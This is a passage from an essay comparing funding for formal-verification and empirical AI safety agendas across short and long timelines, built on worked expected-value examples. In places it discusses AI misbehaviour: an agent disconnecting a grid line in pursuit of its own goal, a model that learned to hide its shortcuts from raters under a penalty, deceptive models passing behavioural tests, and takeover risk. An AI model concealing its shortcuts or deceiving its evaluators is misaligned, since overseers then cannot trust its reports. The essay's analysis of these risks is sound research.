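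Even if the reading is perfect, the agent might still disconnect the wrong line, through error or because it has a goal of its own, and the theorem doesn't cover the agent. Every verified component could work exactly as proved during the resulting blackout. Ruling out such a blackout would require a gatekeeper for the whole grid. The October proofs make the gatekeeper's own software easier to secure, but they don't provide the specification or the world model it needs.

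Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should say which properties of software they have verified instead of calling it "formally verified". Experts used to scrutinise the few verified systems closely, and they still found bugs. They can't check the many proofs that AI now produces as closely. A company in a race would have a strong incentive to advertise an AI product as "verified" when only a few libraries inside it had been.

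### Evidence that specification and modelling are faster too

The fairly clear next milestone in software is to produce a specification of OpenSSL that covers every legal way of using it, have people review it in weeks, and then prove that OpenSSL meets it. This would show that AI can make a large specification reviewable as well as quick to write.

For provable safety, the more important test is on a physical system. A small team with AI help could try to model a regional power grid that nobody has formally modelled, and record all the human hours spent, including review. An independent group would plant errors in the specification to see how many the reviewers caught. The team would then compare the model with operating records it had not seen. Every recorded event should fall within the range the model allows, and that range should be narrow enough for a verifier to certify a useful controller.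 If all this took a few months instead of several years, Dickson's objection would lose most of its force for systems of this kind.

Part of the delay would remain however capable the AI was. The grid controller in the earlier example takes about 3.15 million steps a year. If the model made no errors during a year of records, and each step was an independent test, statisticians could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about one in a million. That bound guarantees only about a 5% chance of getting through the next year safely. Guaranteeing a 99% chance from records alone would take roughly 300 years of error-free data from one grid, or one year from 300 similar grids. Engineers can do much better by arguing from physics, but they would still need some observations, and AI can't speed up the events they need to observe, such as winter storms.

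A commenter on Nesov's essay made a similar point about ageing research, which depends on observing very slow processes. The more data people collect now, the easier it will be for AI to take over that research later. Grid operators could also start keeping the records that a future world model will need, long before anybody knows how to build the model.

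## Whether formal work pays off mainly where risk is already lower

Even if AI takes over most of the proving, a guarantee that depends on years of modelling and observation is more likely to be ready on a long timeline than on a short one. Long timelines are probably also safer in general, because everyone else has more time too. Critics of provable safety can therefore argue that it would mostly arrive in futures where it is less necessary. They may well be right, but that doesn't settle whether formal work should be funded.

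### How much an extra agenda adds

An agenda makes a difference only if everything else would have failed and it then succeeds. In any one scenario, its added value is therefore

chance of the scenario × chance that all other safeguards fail there × chance that the agenda then works and developers use it

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) uses a similar product for extinction risks in general, multiplying the chance that a catastrophe starts, the chance that it becomes global and the chance that it kills everyone. Reducing one of these by 0.1 lowers the overall risk by 0.025 if the other two are 0.5, but by only 0.001 if they are 0.1. A given improvement is therefore worth more where the other defences are weak. This seems to count against an agenda that works best when the other defences are strong.

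Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance of a short timeline, on which all other safeguards fail half the time and a formal agenda has a 2% chance of working and being in use. There is a 40% chance of a long timeline, on which the other safeguards fail 15% of the time and the formal agenda has a 20% chance. Its added value is then

Short: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.006

Long: 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.012

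The agenda lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1.8 percentage points, and two thirds of that reduction comes from the safer scenario. With these numbers, then, the critics are right that formal work helps mainly where risk is already lower. But a 15% chance of catastrophe is still enormous, and cutting it to 12% does more good than cutting a 50% chance to 49%. The short timeline accounts for five sixths of the total risk, but a funder who considered only that scenario would miss most of the benefit of formal work.

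Small changes in the assumptions could also shift the balance between the two scenarios. If the formal agenda's chance on a short timeline rose from 2% to 4%, both scenarios would contribute equally, and above 4% most of the value would come from the more dangerous one. Automated proof might raise the chance that much if modelling and review sped up as well. The contributions would also be equal if the other safeguards failed only 7.5% of the time on a long timeline, because formal work would then have fewer failures to prevent.

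A funder has to compare this with what else the money could buy. Suppose an empirical agenda costs the same and, when existing safeguards would miss a catastrophe, has a 5% chance of preventing it on a short timeline and a 10% chance on a long one. The table gives the reduction in the overall chance of catastrophe, in percentage points.

| | From short timelines | From long timelines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
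| Formal agenda | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Empirical agenda | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The empirical agenda scores slightly higher. If short and long timelines were equally likely, each agenda would be worth 2.0 points, and if long timelines were more likely, the formal agenda would score higher. A real grant would buy only a small fraction of an agenda, but the comparison would still hold as long as each grant bought the same fraction.

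### If haste hurts every agenda equally

The belief that haste would defeat every research agenda is a weaker reason to fund empirical work than it may seem to someone who worries about short timelines.

In the example, haste cuts the formal agenda's chance of success to a tenth, from 20% to 2%. If it did the same to the empirical agenda, that agenda's chance would fall from 10% to 1%, and its total value would drop to 0.9 points, half that of the formal one. Like the formal agenda, it would then get two thirds of its value from the safer scenario. The formal agenda would remain twice as valuable if both were cut by any other equal proportion. So if haste is a shared cause of failure that reduces every agenda's chance of success by the same proportion, it gives no reason to prefer empirical ones.

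The case against formal work depends on haste harming empirical work less. This is plausible, since a monitor, unlike a world model, can be useful within weeks. But anyone who relies on this must also accept that the agendas don't all fail together, and that funding a mixture of fast and slow work gives some protection against a rush.

A consistent position in between is that haste hurts both kinds of research but hurts formal work more. This seems to best fit the evidence on how the two kinds work. The evidence doesn't show how much more, and which grant is better depends on that. In the example, the formal agenda keeps 10% of its effectiveness in a rush. The empirical agenda does at least as well only if it keeps 40% or more, so that its chance falls from 10% to no lower than 4%. Nobody has measured how much effectiveness a real agenda of either kind keeps in a rush.

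### Dangers that trial and error can't find

How dangerous a future is depends on whether developers can solve alignment by trial and error, as well as on its date. Wentworth (2022) argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that if they can, people will probably survive anyway, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk should concentrate on futures where trial and error fails.

One of Wentworth's examples is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback similarly rewards a model wherever human raters overlook a problem. The accident that Google reported in October 2026, in which a penalty led a model to stop mentioning many of its shortcuts, looks much like this.

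In another of his examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator and never thinks to ask whether people could turn it into a bomb. The generator works perfectly in every test. Leaded petrol is a similar case from real life. It made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory test of an engine would have revealed the harm, which became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

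Suppose that on half of all short timelines, trial and error can find the fatal problem, and existing safeguards fail 10% of the time. On the other half, it can't, and the safeguards fail 90% of the time. The average failure rate is still 50%. If an extra empirical method helps only in the first case and a formal method only in the second, the formal method adds as much value even if it is one-ninth as likely to work. So at any given date, formal work might pay off mainly where the risk is higher.

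Wentworth's examples only partly support formal verification, which he wasn't arguing for in particular. A gatekeeper that requires a proof doesn't rely on anyone noticing bad behaviour, so it could help against a model that hides its intentions. It wouldn't help with the fusion generator unless someone had thought to address the risk of bombs in the specification.

The boundary between the two kinds of future can also move. Researchers who learn to read a model's internal workings may expose a problem that no behavioural test could find, and developers can then work on it by trial and error. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers a more ambitious approach, in which developers start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in situations like those in its training, and carefully improve it until it accepts correction everywhere. But the essay predicts that an attempt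 to build a superintelligence that accepts correction would fail, and calls the idea reckless.

Wentworth's argument supports grants for empirical work that exposes hidden problems and for formal work aimed at deception. It gives much weaker support to grants for empirical work that trains away problems everyone can already see, partly because companies have commercial reasons to do that work themselves.

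### Forethought's comparison of three dates

In January 2026 the research group Forethought compared scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, the company that achieves this is probably one of today's leading American companies, governments have barely begun to use AI, and there is no binding international agreement. By 2035 the leader is still probably American, but China has a substantial chance of leading, and institutions have had a decade to get used to AI. By 2045 the two countries are about equally likely to lead.

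Forethought expects the risk of an AI takeover to be highest in the 2027 scenario, because fewer people and less money will have gone into preventing it and researchers will know less. Progress after automation is also likely to be faster, which makes it harder for weaker, trusted models to control stronger ones.

One counterargument is that long timelines may be less safe than they look. Today's models acquire a good understanding of human values by learning from human writing. A later kind of AI, such as one that learned from scratch to win strategy games, might be much harder to align. In that case, formal methods that don't depend on how developers build a system would be more valuable on long timelines.

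The analysis then considers how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover, which the formula above leaves out. Two researchers each estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, of avoiding other catastrophes, of people with good enough values having influence, and of their later reflection and bargaining going well. For 2027, one of them gave 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21. For 2035, the same researcher gave 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, which multiply to 0.27, or 29% more. The other researcher's totals were far lower, at 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035, but the increase was larger, at 54%. Forethought concludes that the future is worth about 30 to 50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one.

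The estimates fall again for 2045, to 0.14 and 0.043. (The first researcher's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, but that is still below the 2027 estimate.) The main reason is that authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then, whereas on short timelines the main worry is that a handful of people seize power.

The comparison between the two agendas in the table therefore depends on which long timeline is meant. If it resembles 2035, the benefits in the long-timeline column are worth 30 to 50% more, and at 50% the formal and empirical agendas tie. If it resembles 2045, the benefits are worth less than the table shows, and the formal agenda falls further behind. A guarantee that takes ten years could therefore be worth considerably more than one that takes twenty, for reasons unrelated to AI safety in the narrow sense.

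These numbers are too uncertain to support strong conclusions. Forethought calls its work a rough research note, and the researchers say the shortest timeline could easily have come out best if they had made the estimates on a different day. They care more about the general point that the value of averting a takeover depends on the scenario.

They also give different advice to people with time and people with money. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should focus on short timelines if they can reduce takeover risk there by at least 30 to 50% more than they could on the 2035 timeline. The empirical agenda in the example meets this threshold, since it lowers the risk by 2.5 points if the timeline is short and 1.5 points if it is long, which is 67% more. The formal agenda does not, since it lowers the risk by 1 point if the timeline is short and 3 points if it is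 long.

Funders, by contrast, should plan for dates closer to 2035. They are unlikely to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, because new organisations need time to grow and new researchers need time to learn. Longer timelines may also include a period when funders can buy large amounts of AI labour that people can still control. This somewhat favours the formal grant, especially if the funder saves part of the money to pay for AI labour later.

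### Early scenarios get less work

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives the most explicit argument for concentrating on early arrival. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort raises the chance of solving it by roughly the same amount. One extra researcher then raises that chance ten times as much in a field of ten as in a field of a hundred. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each of them makes more difference.

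Cotton-Barratt asked a few colleagues for rough estimates and used the medians. They thought AI within 20 years was 0.22 times as likely as AI in the 50 years after that. But work on the early case would be 1.5 times as well targeted, and the later case would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on early arrival seemed over three times as valuable as extra work on later arrival.

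A second model had the opposite result, with work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. It was based on the assumption that today's work attracts more people, who attract others in turn, until AI arrives, so an early start on the later problem has decades to compound. The colleagues' guesses also varied so much that using a different person's guesses could reverse the result.

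Both models now need new inputs. The early period was due to end in about 2035, and many forecasters expect transformative AI before then. Updating that ratio alone would push both models strongly towards early scenarios, but the other guesses are just as old.

Diminishing returns apply across research agendas as well as across dates. If a formal agenda had a fifth as many researchers as an empirical one and the two problems were otherwise alike, an extra researcher would do about five times as much good on the formal side. Under the second model, the value of a formal grant also depends on whether it trains people and draws others in, since building up the field this way is one of the main advantages of starting early.

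A 2026 post in the newsletter Multiplier gives a newer estimate. It starts with Ryan Greenblatt's rough guess about when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI, which places 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. The post triples the weight of the first period, because so few people are working on it, and divides the weight of the last by three. After rescaling, the shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

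For a formal project that would start to be useful in 2033, the weighting lowers the share of important decisions still to come from 60% to 32%. The weights are weak evidence, since the post adapts them from survey answers to a slightly different question and says they may be totally wrong.

Multiplier also argues that research aimed at long timelines has two disadvantages: more people will be working on the problem by then, and today's researchers have to guess what AI development will look like. The need to guess seems less serious for formal work than for most research. A gatekeeper can check what an AI proposes without knowing how the AI works, and the physics of power grids doesn't depend on who leads the race. But the problem still applies fully to adoption, because nobody can know which companies or regulators would have to accept a guarantee in 2035.

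Ord draws a similar lesson in *Broad Timelines*, where he recommends being less keen on plans tailored to today's companies and politics. His rough guess is that a person's best option, if it takes five to ten years to pay off, is still the best about half the time after accounting for uncertain timelines. He still wants governments and academics to hedge more against early arrival, but he worries that people who already work on AI safety may have gone from hedging to betting on an early date.

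Whether a grant for formal work is a good hedge therefore depends on what others are funding. A government that has made no preparations should probably begin with monitoring and testing. A foundation in a field that already has many two-year projects has more reason to fund a ten-year one.

### Work that can't wait

Another reason to favour quick work is that people can turn to slower projects later if AI doesn't arrive soon. If it does, they must do the urgent work now. Expecting AI too early wastes some effort, but that is better than expecting it too late, which may be fatal.

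This is convincing only for projects that can start late. Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in either year 4 or year 10. A formal project that takes five years can wait until year 4 has passed without dangerous AI and still finish in year 9 or 10. A project that takes eight years has to start by year 2, before anyone knows which date is right. Forethought makes the same point more generally, saying that putting off long-timeline work sometimes has drawbacks.

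Before postponing a grant for formal work, a funder should ask how long the work would take with the AI help likely to be available later. The funder can probably postpone proofs, but can't postpone collecting operating records, training people to judge specifications, or getting rival states to agree on what a proof should show.

Starting early also has a drawback, which Ord called nearsightedness in his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project: people see distant problems poorly, so they may work on the wrong one. He thought that specific research done too soon could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. At the time, surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, so there seemed to be decades to wait. There is much less room for delay now, but the warning still applies to detailed specifications for systems that may never be built. General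 tools for writing and checking specifications are less likely to be wasted.

ARIA's programme shows that a funder can support formal work without assuming a long timeline. Under Ammann's new plan for Safeguarded AI, the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA also hopes that AI companies will use its open-source tools to train their models, since a proof checker gives feedback that is hard to cheat. Companies would then have a commercial reason to adopt the tools even in a race. Adoption could raise the formal agenda's 2% chance on a short timeline, although it might also make the models more capable sooner.

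### Planning for the futures where success is possible

People who think short timelines are nearly hopeless sometimes plan as if the timeline will be long. Card players call this "playing to your outs", where a player who can win only by drawing a certain card plays as if it will come. This reasoning favors the formal agenda, which lowers the risk by 3 percentage points if the timeline is long, compared with 1.5 for the empirical agenda.

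But this ignores the 60% chance of a short timeline, in which the empirical agenda does most of its good. When both scenarios are weighted by probability, the empirical agenda scores 2.1 points and formal work scores 1.8. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a short timeline as certain. The empirical agenda then looks two and a half times as good as formal work, but this overlooks the 40% chance that formal work has the time it needs.

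Playing to one's outs is right if quick methods have no chance of working on a short timeline. The empirical agenda would then be worth only the 0.6 points it adds on long timelines, while the formal agenda would be worth at least 1.2. MIRI's leaders hold roughly this view of empirical work, but they are almost as doubtful about formal work, so they favor a halt instead. A funder who gives quick methods even a 4% chance on a short timeline should keep that scenario in the calculation, because the two agendas are equally valuable at that level.

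### When a correlated agenda still earns a place

An agenda can be vulnerable to haste and still be worth funding. In the earlier example, all five agendas fail together 40% of the time. Adding a sixth with the same weakness would lower that by 2.7 percentage points. About 1.9 of those points would come from cases where research is rushed, even though the new agenda works in only 1 in 20 of them, because the other five so often fail in those cases.

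A sixth agenda with the same overall failure rate, but unaffected by haste, would lower the risk by 11 points, about four times as much as the correlated agenda would. The correlated agenda is therefore the better buy only if it costs less than a quarter as much, which could easily be true of a small extension to an existing monitoring project.

A slow formal agenda could do worse than either. If it worked half the time in calm conditions and never in a rush, it would lower the risk by only 0.8 percentage points, because in calm conditions the other five agendas all fail together 3% of the time. Critics of formal work have this situation in mind, and if the real world resembles it, they are right to fund other work instead.

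The 3% figure, however, holds only if the five agendas fail independently when nobody is in a hurry. If all five rely on behavioural tests, and in 15% of calm futures a deceptive model can pass every test, then all five would fail together nearly 18% of the time in calm conditions. A formal agenda that didn't rely on those tests, and still worked half the time, would lower the overall risk by 4.4 points instead of 0.8. It would beat the sixth ordinary agenda, despite being useless in a rush, because it doesn't depend on the same tests as the other five.

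The best choice also depends on the funder's budget. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find that spreading money across several defences is usually best only when the budget is fairly large, because the cheapest improvements to any one defence soon run out. A small foundation might reasonably fund a single empirical grant. A government that has already paid for nine similar monitors will probably get more from a first serious attempt to model a power grid than from a tenth monitor.
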